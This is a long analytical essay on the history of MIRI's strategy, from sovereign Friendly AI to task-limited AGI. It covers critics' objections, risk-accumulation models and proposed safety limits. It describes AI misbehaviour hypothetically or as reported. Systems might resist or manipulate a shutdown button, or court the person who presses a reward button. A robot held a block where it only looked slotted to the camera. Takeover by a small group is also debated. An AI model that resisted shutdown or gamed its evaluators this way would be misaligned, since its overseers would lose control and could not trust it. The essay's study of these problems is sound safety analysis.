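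The change of wording in 2013 was a compromise between Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. In a post on MIRI's website that June, *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*, Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or at least a functional equivalent, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser hoped that this would not be necessary, though he said he had to stay open to the possibility that it would be the wisest course. When they revised the bylaws in early 2013, they put the words "as necessary" before the aim of building such an AI. The institute kept that option but was no longer committed to it.

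The two men also had somewhat different reasons for MIRI's turn from strategy research to technical research at the start of 2013. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky's expectations were concentrated on certain developments while his own were more spread out, but that he too thought technical work had to begin. One worry in the conversation was that the easiest route to AGI was probably a huge patchwork of machine learning and narrower programs, structured quite unlike a system designed for safety from the beginning. That would strengthen the case for a project built around safety, because MIRI could not expect to make an ordinary AI project safe by giving it some theorems near the end.

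### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptographic software library, shared most of Yudkowsky's assumptions about the danger but opposed the plan. He says he began arguing against it in 2004. In the passage he quotes from that year, he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicizing the dangers of unsafe AI and studying other routes, such as making humans more intelligent. He made his argument about what a small team can know most clearly in his later writing.

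In 2013 Wei Dai made that argument from the history of philosophy, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. Philosophers have made much progress but have almost never solved an important problem so completely that they agree nothing remains to be said. A Friendly AI design would contain many philosophical assumptions, some unstated, and the AI might make them permanent. Wei Dai asked how a team could ever be sure enough of them. A defender of MIRI's approach cited ideas such as Bayesian decision theory as real progress. Wei Dai replied that these ideas had once looked very good but turned out to be incomplete or not quite right.

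If a design rests on fifty independent assumptions, and the team has a 99% chance of being right about each, the chance that all fifty are right is only about 61%. Some mistakes would do little harm, however, and CEV was partly an attempt to reduce the number of questions the team had to settle. The team would not need to know whether equality matters more than liberty, for example, because the AI would work out what people would conclude after much more thought. But the team would still have to decide how to extrapolate a person's wishes, whose wishes to include and how the AI should make decisions. A mistake about any of these could corrupt the process meant to correct the other mistakes.

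*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* restates the case against MIRI's plan of about 2013 as five objections. Wei Dai thinks these objections were good enough at the time, even for someone who expected alignment to be technically easy.

1. MIRI was relying on its own new and controversial metaethics, meaning its own account of what moral claims are and what makes them true.
2. Some safety problems are "illegible", which means that they are hard to notice or to explain to the people making the decision. A small team could not be confident that it had found them all. If it was careful enough to hold back for that reason, the plan was pointless, and if it launched anyway, the plan was reckless.
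3. If the plan otherwise worked, a small group would at some stage have had the power to alter or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted to pause AI to get attention and resources.

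Wei Dai compared the problem of hidden mistakes to cryptography. Researchers publish proofs that an encryption method is secure, and the whole field has a reason to look for flaws, but years later someone sometimes finds that a proof relied on a false assumption, perhaps about what an attacker can do. This happens even though cryptographers have studied their much simpler problem in public for decades. Wei Dai would want thousands of excellent researchers to examine a Friendly AI design for years or decades, and he thought a team working in secret and in a hurry could not arrange such a review.

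Carl Shulman, one of the institute's researchers, had offered a partial answer about fourteen years earlier. He expected a good team to set very high standards of proof and to know its own limits. He also argued that one purpose of a small team was to be able to abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks events have supported Shulman. MIRI spent several years on confidential research, possibly to build an aligned system, then concluded that the work would not succeed and changed course.

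MIRI's decision is good evidence that it could stop when it knew it had failed, but Wei Dai worries more about a team that wrongly believes it has succeeded. He considers Yudkowsky overconfident, partly because of his claim to have solved metaethics. Dai had once asked Yudkowsky how his colleagues would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Dai also thinks it was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell well short of working, because designs that almost worked might have destroyed the world. Another researcher in the discussion accepted that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident about finding a solution, but saw no sign that he would have mistaken a bad one for a good one. That researcher also argued that cryptography experts can know that a system is secure in certain respects, even though many amateurs are wrong about their own systems.

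The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, replied more generally that the first four objections describe very bad things that are almost unavoidable. He argued that superintelligence depends more on good ideas than on huge amounts of computing power, so somebody will eventually build it. He thought an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would have better procedures but would still rely on doubtful philosophy, overlook hidden problems and put a few people in a position to seize power. He understood the original pitch to be that the plan was very bad and every other plan was worse, so a critic has to compare it with an alternative to answer it.

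Wei Dai proposed instead to delay AI and invest in raising human intelligence, through cloning or embryo selection, until a generation of exceptionally able researchers could take over the problem. Byrnes pointed out that today's geniuses mostly don't work on Friendly AI and have probably done more to advance dangerous AI. Having more of them might speed up both kinds of research. Yudkowsky himself had written, in a passage that Habryka quoted, that he was not confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing humans, and that he might change jobs if he found a better enhancement technique.

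Much depends on how long the world can delay AI. If it can do so for forty years, Wei Dai's objections are close to decisive, since nobody has to accept a small team's judgement on a question the team can't check. If the delay is only five years, children born from embryos selected today will still be in kindergarten, and Byrnes's comparison becomes much more relevant.

The fifth objection has weaker support. Wei Dai cites an account that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard of the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes replied that this shows the effect of Yudkowsky's talks and introductions, which MIRI could have avoided while still trying to build a Friendly AI. He guessed that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, had expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful and so had no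 reason to race it.

### Whether the plan was to take over the world

Wei Dai originally described MIRI's plan for reducing the risk of human extinction as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Habryka objected that, in roughly a decade of spending several hours a week with MIRI researchers, he had understood their main plan as making progress on alignment, creating a public field that could help, and improving the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. He saw an enormous moral difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever is going to build a very powerful AI anyway on how to use it safely.

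Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, replied that MIRI had at least encouraged others to think seriously about using an aligned AI to take over. She thought MIRI's own intentions were harder to establish, partly because so much of its work was confidential. Wei Dai then changed his wording to a "world-altering" Friendly AI. He added that the debate he was describing took place more than twelve years earlier, before Habryka knew the organization well, and suggested that people at MIRI had wanted different things.

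Much of the disagreement is therefore about dates. For the period up to about 2011, Yudkowsky's own words are strong evidence that the institute meant to build the system itself, but they are much weaker evidence about MIRI in the years when Habryka knew it.

"Take over the world" fairly describes the position the AI would have held. It would have been able to stop any rival project anywhere, which would have made it a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The phrase is misleading if it suggests that Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted to rule, because CEV was meant to give the programmers no more say than anyone else. But CEV would only have governed an AI already programmed to follow it. Until the launch, the same few people could have given the system a different goal, and outsiders would have had to trust them not to.

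## Why the danger had to be ended, not only survived once

A sovereign AI would have dealt with later projects as part of its work, but a project with a smaller aim would not. Suppose a careful team builds an AGI that does what its operators ask, and they use it to cure diseases and design better batteries. A less patient team can still build an unaligned one the following year, because the first team's care protects people only from its own system. By about 2015, some writers on AI strategy were therefore asking how anyone could end the period in which a single project might cause a catastrophe.

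### Drexler's leading force and active shields

The engineer K. Eric Drexler had already made a similar argument about nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected people to build "assemblers", tiny machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He thought that if a few of these self-copying machines got loose, they might destroy the biosphere. He also worried about advanced AI, and his chapter on strategy covers both technologies.

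Drexler found most of the obvious responses inadequate. Researchers who refuse to do dangerous work leave it to others. A country that bans the work gives the lead to a government the ban doesn't reach. A worldwide ban would need a clear line between permitted and forbidden research, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI. Each step also brings medical, economic and military benefits. Inspectors could not rule out that a laboratory, or even a hacker in a basement, was close to a breakthrough, whereas nuclear reactors are large enough to look for. Enforcing a ban by war would mean occupying hostile nuclear powers and then watching the whole world forever.

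He didn't expect a balance of power to last either. A country could be several years behind its rivals in ordinary military technology and still roughly match them, but with fast replicators or advanced AI he thought a lag of one day could be fatal. Even if joint development with the Soviet Union kept the two sides level, each could remove the threat from the other by striking first, like two gunmen with their weapons drawn. A balance between them also wouldn't protect against accidents, hobbyists or other countries.

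Drexler proposed an "active shield", an automated defence that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight infections. The "leading force", whoever was ahead in the technology race, would build it, and Drexler hoped this would be a group of cooperating democracies. The leading force would need a comfortable lead, because people who feared losing might panic. It would use that lead to develop the shield in sealed laboratories, with deliberately limited assemblers. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineering, a year of it would produce a million years' worth of progress. Drexler also expected the leading force to use its temporary military advantage to stop opponents from catching up, so the shield would only have to defeat whatever attackers could build in secret.

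That expectation is in some tension with Drexler's advice that the democracies should avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. A shield that can stop a secret laboratory in a hostile country has to work inside that country. His partial solution was a defence that responds only to a narrow kind of threat, such as a system in space that fires at any massive flight of missiles, whichever side launches it. That works best when an attack is easy to recognize, but a dangerous AI project may look much like a harmless one from the outside.

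At least one AI strategist, Bostrom, cited Drexler's book. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he took the term "active shield" from it and predicted a period of vulnerability before anyone could build one. Drexler later became a senior research fellow at FHI and worked on risks from AI, according to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*. It is harder to tell how much his arguments influenced the later ones. MIRI's 2017 list has a similar sequence, from a comfortable lead to a protective technology, but does not mention him.

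### How small risks accumulate

Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI, gave the argument a simple mathematical form in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015). He supposed that at some point each AI project would carry some risk of existential catastrophe. Humanity's chance of survival would then fall exponentially until someone ended the period of risk.

If each project has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5% risk per project and two projects a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If someone ends the danger after three years, only six projects have run, and the chance of survival is about 74%.

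| Risk per project | Survival after 3 years | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 74% | 36% | less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 94% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 82% |

If the first of the twenty projects is perfectly safe but does nothing about the others, the chance of surviving the decade rises only from 36% to 38%. Making every project five times safer, so that each carries a 1% risk, helps much more. Over ten years, it even does better than ending the danger after three years. But it isn't enough over a century, because the 1% risks keep adding up.

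A year earlier, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey 2014) had described a catastrophe much like the one in MIRI's cancer-cure example, except that the system spreads its infrastructure and neutralizes threats all over the world. Dewey thought such an accident would become likely over many uses. If each use carries a risk, rather than each project, the danger could accumulate much faster. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per use, the chance of surviving a thousand uses is about 37%, and a single company might reach a thousand uses in a day.

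### Four ways to end the period

In the 2015 chapter, Dewey set three conditions for any strategy. It should still work if governments nationalize, regulate or restrict projects. It has to allow for the extra difficulty of controlling an AI, on top of building one. And it has to succeed even though many projects will be unable or unwilling to do the extra work. This last condition rules out simply publishing a solution and hoping everyone uses it.

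He found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the danger. Each looks stronger on some of his conditions than on others:

- International coordination relies on the reasons and powers governments will have to reduce the risk, so government involvement helps it. It also doesn't need anyone to have solved the control problem already. But it has to cover every country where someone could build a dangerous system, and it has to last. Drexler's objections about where to draw the line and how to inspect for software apply here, though they have less force if AGI needs huge numbers of specialized chips.
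- A sovereign AI could stop projects that refuse to take precautions, and could go on doing so indefinitely. Its makers would have to solve the control problem in a very demanding form, and a government that learned of their plan might seize the project or shut it down.
- An AI-empowered project uses AI to give its human operators the ability to end the danger. The AI needs to be safe only for the work they give it, which may be a great deal easier. The operators, or a government that takes over from them, would hold enormous power, so much depends on how they behave.
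- Some other decisive technological advantage, such as Drexler's nanotechnology, might let people stop dangerous projects without first having to align an AGI. The technology would have to arrive before AGI, and it could bring serious dangers of its own.

Dewey had been doubtful about plans on this scale. In his 2014 talk he listed extreme surveillance and a controlled intelligence explosion with humane values as examples of "radical solutions", but thought that planning a complete solution was probably too hard because people lacked the information. He suggested gradually improving future people's knowledge of the risks, their ability to coordinate and their technical safety knowledge. His model was climate science, and he warned that the process might take tens or hundreds of years. At a 5% risk per project and two projects a year, humanity would probably not survive the first decade. Gradual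 improvement therefore makes most sense if dangerous projects are still far away, or if the improvements reduce the risk along the way.

### Whether the risk would stay constant

The exponential fall depends on each project being about as dangerous as the one before, whatever happened earlier. There are at least three reasons to doubt this.

The risks may have a common cause. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that no project causes a catastrophe, or hard, so that each project has a 10% chance of causing one. The first project still carries a 5% risk, but the chance of surviving twenty projects is about 56%, compared with 36% if the risks were independent, and it never falls below 50%, however many projects follow.

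Later projects may also learn from earlier ones. If the first carries a 5% risk and each new project is a tenth less dangerous than the last, the chance of surviving an endless series of them is about 60%. The danger then fades without anyone having to end it. Aviation became much safer in roughly this way, but investigators learned from thousands of crashes, none of which threatened the rest of the world. People could learn a lot from small AI failures, but very little if the first serious failure killed everyone.

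A near-disaster might persuade governments to ban all dangerous work for good. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing a frightening but survivable accident that leads to such a ban. The accident is twice as likely to come first, so humanity survives about two-thirds of the time. This assumes that governments react quickly and that the ban holds, which is optimistic given Drexler's objections.

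The danger would also grow as AGI becomes cheaper to build, because there will be more projects and less careful people will be able to run them. If the number of projects starts at two a year and doubles annually, fourteen will run in the first three years. If each carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving those three years is 49%, compared with 74% at a steady two projects a year.

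These assumptions affect how much danger a project might accept to end the period of risk. Suppose a project has a one-in-three chance of causing the catastrophe itself, but would end the danger if it succeeded. With a constant 5% risk from each of twenty other projects, its 67% chance of success looks far better than the 36% chance of surviving the decade without it. If the others would learn from experience, as in the example above, the chance of surviving without it rises to 60%. If near-disasters would lead to an effective ban, the project's advantage disappears. A project that underestimated its own risk, or overestimated everyone else's, could make things worse while believing that it had no choice. Dewey's model is a good reason to take later projects seriously, but its conclusions depend heavily on numbers that are mostly guesses.

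### MIRI's reasoning from a good future to the present

MIRI put the end of the danger in the middle of the longer argument in its 2017 fundraising appeal, which works backwards from a good future. The full list has eight steps:

1. Humanity works out the best long-run future it can, taking all sentient beings into account, and brings it about.
2. Before that, there is a stable period in which people can gain the knowledge and abilities they need to reach sound conclusions.
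3. Before the stable period can begin, someone ends the acute risk period.
4. Those who end it use a technology that reduces the risk.
5. They develop the technology with the help of task-directed AGI, which carries out limited tasks set by its operators.
6. The developers build a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.
7. They succeed because an "operationally adequate" project has a technological lead (7a), and because its developers understand in detail how their system works (7b).
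8. Leading researchers have already steered the field towards designs that are relatively easy to understand and align.

MIRI included the stable period because it thought people knew very little about which long-run future would be best. Someone who rushed to settle the question might choose the wrong goal, or choose a good one and carry it out badly. If an AGI then enforced the choice, later generations might be unable to correct it. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017, Yudkowsky (2022) gave the example of a decision on Earth that emulations (human minds running on computers) are not real people. If nearly everyone in the distant future is an emulation, that decision could leave 99.9% of the population without civil rights. He thought this could be much worse than extinction.

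Time pressure makes such mistakes more likely, since people who expect a rival to destroy the world next year can't spend decades on moral philosophy. In the discussion of the same document, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he expected people to need decades of working with AGI before they could safely build one fully aligned with human values. Another participant, Mitchell Porter, preferred to work out how to implement coherent extrapolated volition before AGI arrived and to spread the knowledge widely, so that whoever built AGI first would know what to do. Bensinger said he could imagine supporting this if he were confident that AGI was more than two hundred years away, but he put most of his probability on scenarios such as AGI arriving in eight or twenty-five years.

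Bensinger also pointed out that a stable period lets people wait but doesn't require them to. If they solved the remaining problems quickly, they could move on. But waiting has its own risks. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) distinguishes state risk, which builds up while society remains in a dangerous condition, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. Dewey's risk comes from each attempt to build an AI, so it stops growing when the attempts stop. The risk of nuclear war would continue through a stable period unless people dealt with that too.

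MIRI's case for delaying irreversible decisions seems strong, but it also applies to the decision to end the acute risk period. The people who made that decision would be acting in a hurry, perhaps in secret, and could not easily undo it. MIRI's reasoning depends on this being a much smaller choice than deciding the whole future. That may be true if they only stop dangerous AI projects and leave other questions open, but they might be tempted to do more.

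The fourth and fifth steps depend on a forecast about technology. MIRI thought several future technologies could end the acute risk period but expected AGI to arrive before any of them. MIRI did not name these technologies, but Issa Rice, a reader who asked what they were, guessed that they included whole brain emulation and human intelligence enhancement. MIRI also left open who would build the AGI. The builder might be a small startup or a large multinational collaboration, depending on how much money and equipment early AGI needed.

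In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky gave a blunter reason for requiring a new technology. He saw no way for a few coordinated projects to stop somebody else from building a deadly AGI three months to two years later. He thought even a handful of major governments would fail unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. Agreement among the leading projects would therefore give them a little time, which they would have to use to find a way to stop everyone else.

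Working backwards from success can produce a sequence that is unlikely as a whole, even if each step is the most likely way to reach the one before it. If each of the seven links between the eight steps has an 80% chance of being the route that a good future takes, given the steps before it, the whole chain describes only about 21% of good futures. MIRI partly allowed for this by saying in a footnote that other paths were less likely but still deserved some of the world's resources.

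The list was not MIRI's own plan. MIRI's research concerned only the last step, where it hoped to become less confused about reasoning and decision-making. MIRI thought developers had to choose suitable designs early, because most approaches to AGI would take years to make safe afterwards, if they could be made safe at all. Developers went on to build large neural networks whose internal workings they only partly understand, which is close to the opposite of what the eighth step called for.

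*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* also corrected readers who took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible and deploy at once. MIRI meant that developers should work extremely hard on alignment and give the system only the capabilities the job required, because each extra capability is another thing to align and another place where the system can fail. MIRI did not intend these limits to make up for poor safety work, since a good design should still work, or fail safely, if the system turned out to be much smarter than its makers intended.

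### What an adequate project would need

MIRI promised in 2017 to say more about what would make a project operationally adequate. Yudkowsky had already written a fuller account that November, in reply to an AI researcher who asked him what a good project would look like. MIRI repeatedly failed to produce a revision it was happy with, and published his draft with light editing in May 2022.

Yudkowsky assessed projects on six dimensions, each with several levels of performance. The lowest level was "token", and he considered anything below "adequate" insufficient.

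| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in control are not opposed to the very idea of aligning AGI. | Everyone in command understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the system. |
| Closure (keeping research private) | Staff can keep some discoveries secret without paying too high a personal price. | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it. |
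| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building. | Even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the work unnoticed. |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders do not openly praise dictatorship. | Leaders are committed to something like coherent extrapolated volition in the long run, and above all to not destroying or harming humanity themselves. |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that AIs do not automatically obey, and have hired people to work on it. | The project treats alignment as most of the job, and a technical leader who understands it deeply has almost unlimited authority. |
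| Resources | The project can attract more money and good researchers. | The project is two years ahead, and rivals could not obviously catch up by trying. |

Secrecy mattered to Yudkowsky because he expected a project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough to end the danger. Anyone with the code could make that AGI deadly by removing its safeguards and running it at full power. He thought that if the code leaked to the world during that year, everyone would die. A leak to several governments would probably have the same result, because each would fear the others and at least one would misjudge the danger. Even a leak of the main ideas might let a rival build an unaligned version with a tenth of the labour.

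This also explains why Yudkowsky wanted a two-year lead. But in the earlier model, where the average gap is six months, a lead that long occurs only about 2% of the time. So either somebody has to hold rivals back, or a project has to pull ahead much faster than usual. Yudkowsky imagined a single global project with an extra ten years for alignment, but he called it unrealistic and advised people not to attempt it, because he expected the attempt to create a more dangerous competitor.

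Yudkowsky's standard for alignment mindset was especially hard for outsiders to apply. He thought people without that mindset couldn't tell useful caution from empty talk about safety, and he had no written instructions for acquiring it. In practice, he said, a project would probably have to trust him or Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, though he didn't rule out a project with Paul Christiano as its technical leader. He may have been right that very few people understood the problem, but a government or donor could not have used this standard to check whether he was one of them. Wei Dai had a similar worry about a small team judging its own work.

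An adequate project would also have to stay adequate after it succeeded. Yudkowsky expected the first task-directed AGI to be unable to defend against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to keep anyone from building one while constantly supervising their own system. They might let other people make some use of AGI under close watch, but they would keep a veto over every use, including any attempt to enhance human intelligence or implement coherent extrapolated volition. If the organization had a 1% chance each year of becoming reckless or corrupt, it would have about a 26% chance of doing so over a stable period of thirty years.

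## From a sovereign to a task-limited AGI

The minimal aligned AGI in MIRI's 2017 list was a much smaller target than the sovereign Friendly AI that Yudkowsky still had in mind in 2013. He preferred the smaller target mainly because a sovereign might be too hard to build safely. In *Task-directed AGI*, an entry he began in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment, he suggested that aiming for a task-limited AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

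### The tool AI dispute

People had already pressed the institute to consider something less ambitious. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, objecting among other things that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some goal, then explain that action, its likely results and the alternatives. A user who disliked the plan could ignore it.

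Yudkowsky replied the following month. A route planner, he argued, only has to search a road network, and nearly everyone agrees that a quicker route is better. A far more capable system, asked for a cure for cancer, might return the design of a new protein. Releasing that protein would have an enormous number of consequences, and the system would need to know a great deal about what people care about to choose which ones to mention. The user probably couldn't find the missing consequences by reading the design. Yudkowsky didn't rule out a system that only produces plans, but he thought building one would take much the same expertise as building a Friendly AI.

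Karnofsky's proposal lets people reject a plan that looks bad, but it does little to stop a harmful plan that looks good. Yudkowsky's later proposal kept the human check and added limits on the system itself.

### Bostrom's four kinds of system

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted the possible systems into four kinds. If the problem is a new disease, they would behave roughly as follows:

- An oracle answers questions. Doctors ask it which drug would work, and they make the drug.
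- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Doctors tell it to produce the drug, and it runs the laboratory.
- A sovereign needs no orders. It may cure the disease without anyone asking, because it expects people to be better off.
- A tool is software that nobody designed to pursue goals. It might be a much better version of the programs chemists already use to model molecules.

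Bostrom thought the differences between a genie and a sovereign mattered less than they seem. A genie that took every command literally would be dangerous, so a safe one would have to understand and care about what its user meant, which would already make it somewhat like a sovereign. Its makers could have it describe the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation, but they could give a sovereign the same feature.

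He was also doubtful about tools. A program that searches hard enough for a solution may find one its makers never considered. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The winning circuit worked as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. That was harmless, but a much stronger search over plans for the real world might find solutions that were just as unexpected and also harmful.

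### What the system would do

Yudkowsky built on Bostrom's genie to describe a task-directed AGI, which follows a series of human orders and can complete each one with limited effort and resources. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The operators want the system to do only that. It shouldn't paint everything else pink in case some of it counts as a car, use white paint under pink lights because white paint is cheaper, or build tiny self-copying machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are finished.

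He gave several reasons to expect such a system to be easier to make safe than a sovereign. Each of its tasks comes to an end, and it can ask its users questions before and during a task if it notices that something is unclear. It may also need much less power than a sovereign, which would presumably improve itself as far as it could.

Probably the most important reason is that the operators have much less to specify. To cure cancer safely, a system has to avoid killing the patients or causing other serious harm. That is still difficult to describe, but the system doesn't have to know what humanity should do with other galaxies. Even the pink-car task involves some human values, since the system must not use poisonous paint or run over people standing between it and a car.

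Yudkowsky still advised researchers to think about sovereigns first. He thought this was more likely to produce a complete list of problems, and they could then check which ones became easier for a limited system. People who began with the limited system might dismiss some problems too early.

The main disadvantage he saw was that operators would be tempted to misuse the system. The makers of a sovereign could misuse their position mostly while they were building it, but the operators of a task-directed AGI can give it a selfish order whenever they use it. Making the system refuse bad orders would help, but as one reply in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (Soares, 2015) pointed out, the same stubbornness would make the system harder to correct when the AI is wrong.

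### When MIRI changed its target

The surviving documents show when people wrote these ideas down, which may be well after they adopted them. Bostrom's book came out in July 2014. In April 2015, Drexler (2015) presented a related idea at FHI in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. He suggested applying AI's capacity for improving AI to one particular task, to reduce the risk until more complete solutions were ready. Yudkowsky created the Arbital entry on 9 June 2015.

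Yudkowsky called the entry "Genie" at first, and the edit history on LessWrong shows that he changed the definition as well as the name. An early version described a system that relied mainly on people to judge which short-term plans would be good in the long term. Later versions emphasized tasks that a limited effort can complete. An early version also argued against such systems on two main grounds, temptation and the worry that the reduced difficulty might be an illusion. The later entry keeps only temptation. Yudkowsky may have dropped the other argument because he became more confident, or he may just have been tidying the page.

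Two days after he created it, Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant asked which of Dewey's four strategies Soares preferred, and said an aligned sovereign seemed to be the end goal at both MIRI and FHI. Soares had already replied that he mostly agreed with Dewey's paper, but someone else answered this follow-up. That person saw no strongly favoured strategy, and offered this partly as an interpretation of the typical view at FHI.

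Soares's other answers that day are better evidence. He could see only two kinds of route to a good outcome, a very large amount of global coordination or an aligned AGI powerful enough to safely prevent unaligned systems from setting off intelligence explosions. He thought the second was slightly more promising. He found it plausible, though hard to achieve, that the first AI could be strong enough to do this without improving itself. Asked about coherent extrapolated volition, he said that civilization should be much more mature before it considered handing control to anything of that kind. He was describing something very close to the minimal aligned AGI of 2017, though he did not use the term "task-directed AGI".

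In March 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-limited AGI. By August, MIRI planned to start work on a new machine learning research agenda, whose topics included two of the limits Yudkowsky wanted: measuring an AI's impact and making it pursue a goal less intensely. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Eli Tyre recalled an intentional switch around 2016, though he was not confident about the date. He described the new aim as a minimal AI for science and engineering that accepts correction and can stabilize the world. A team of people, probably uploaded to computers, could then solve the full problem of Friendliness. On his account, MIRI had only postponed the sovereign.

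These dates are fairly consistent. Yudkowsky had worked out the idea by June 2015, MIRI was steering research towards it in 2016, and MIRI included it in its published strategy in late 2017. It is still unclear when he came to prefer it, or whether MIRI ever made a single decision to switch.

The reasons for the switch are also partly inferred. In early 2017, MIRI reported that its staff had become moderately more inclined to expect AGI before 2035, partly because the Go-playing program AlphaGo had beaten top human players without any new conceptual breakthrough. Having less time would strengthen the case for a less ambitious target. But most of the evidence for the switch predates this report, so shorter timelines probably reinforced the switch more than they caused it.

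### How to limit the system

Giving a powerful system a limited task is not enough to make it safe. Yudkowsky and his colleagues worked on several kinds of limits but had no complete solution for any of them.

The system first has to identify the task. Suppose one person waves strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam, and a second person in a control room presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The system could learn to pick out strawberries or whatever makes the second person press the button. Both rules fit the training perfectly, but a system that had learned the latter rule might study the person with the button and look for other ways to get it pressed. Something similar has happened on a small scale. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano reported that a robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot had instead held it where it appeared on camera to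 be in the slot. The researchers seem to have fixed this by giving the system the positions of the robot's joints.

One partial remedy is to have the system stay close to its examples. If people show it twenty burritos, it should make another very similar one, so that nobody has to think to include a poisonous burrito as an example of what to avoid. A second remedy is to have the system notice when several rules fit the examples and ask which one is intended. If every photograph of a camouflaged tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an empty forest on a cloudy one, the system should ask whether its users meant tanks or sunshine.

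A low-impact system avoids large side effects of every kind, so that its makers don't have to list the bad ones. Without this limit, a system asked to fill a cauldron might build a self-copying robot that fills it and then floods the surrounding towns. People could teach the system that floods are bad, but only if they thought of floods first. The hope is that "large effect" is a much simpler idea than "bad effect". But a system that tries to minimize change might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's memories so that nobody notices what it changed. It might also cancel the benefits of its own work, for instance by curing a patient and then making sure the number of deaths stays the same.

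Mild optimization means doing the job reasonably well and then stopping. Suppose a system has painted a car and is 99% sure that the car is pink. If its goal is to raise that probability as far as possible, it might add a second coat, then a camera, then armed guards. A low-impact system could go wrong similarly by working as hard as it can to reduce its impact to zero. Letting the system accept any plan above a certain score doesn't solve this, because a plan to build a second, more extreme AI would also pass.

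In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a form of mild optimization. The system starts with a range of plans that people might plausibly come up with, ranks them, and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. If *c* is the average harm from the whole range, the average harm from the system's choice is at most *c*/*q*. Suppose one in a million human plans would cause a disaster. A system that picks from the best 1% then has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing one. But if the job is so hard that only one human plan in a billion would succeed, the system has to pick from the best billionth, and the formula guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore most useful for tasks that people could nearly have done themselves.

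A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* contrasts this with a sovereign, which has to be so good that nobody would want to stop it. Yudkowsky wanted an abort button that also stops anything the system has built or is building, such as nanomachines.

Making a system neutral about such a button is surprisingly hard. Suppose it values a finished paint job at 10 and a shutdown at 2. It then gains 8 by preventing its operators from pressing the button. If they raise the value of a shutdown to 15, it gains 5 by getting them to press it, perhaps by frightening them. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, proposed a correction that makes the two outcomes equal, here by adding 8 to the original value of a shutdown. The system then has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares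 mentioned in 2015 that Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, had found a way to blackmail Armstrong's agent.

The makers might also bar the system from modelling human minds in detail. Yudkowsky called such a system a "behaviorist genie". It could understand chemistry and engineering extremely well but would know very little about people's thoughts, so it would be much less able to work out what to tell the person with the button. This would also reduce the risk that it simulates someone so accurately that the simulation is itself a person who can suffer. But a system that understands people poorly is worse at guessing what they meant, so it would have more trouble identifying the task or deciding which side effects to report.

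Finally, the makers could keep the system's abilities to the minimum the job requires. The car painter would ask before developing a new technology or taking control of more resources. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky thought it better not to run a dangerous search than to run it and try to ensure that it gave the right answer. He saw two obstacles to limiting a system this way. More power helps with almost any task, so incentives to seek it would arise in many places, and the makers would have to remove them. Particular skills also tend to come from more general ones. A system that can learn chemistry from textbooks can probably learn computer security in the same way, so its makers can't simply remove one subject and leave the rest.

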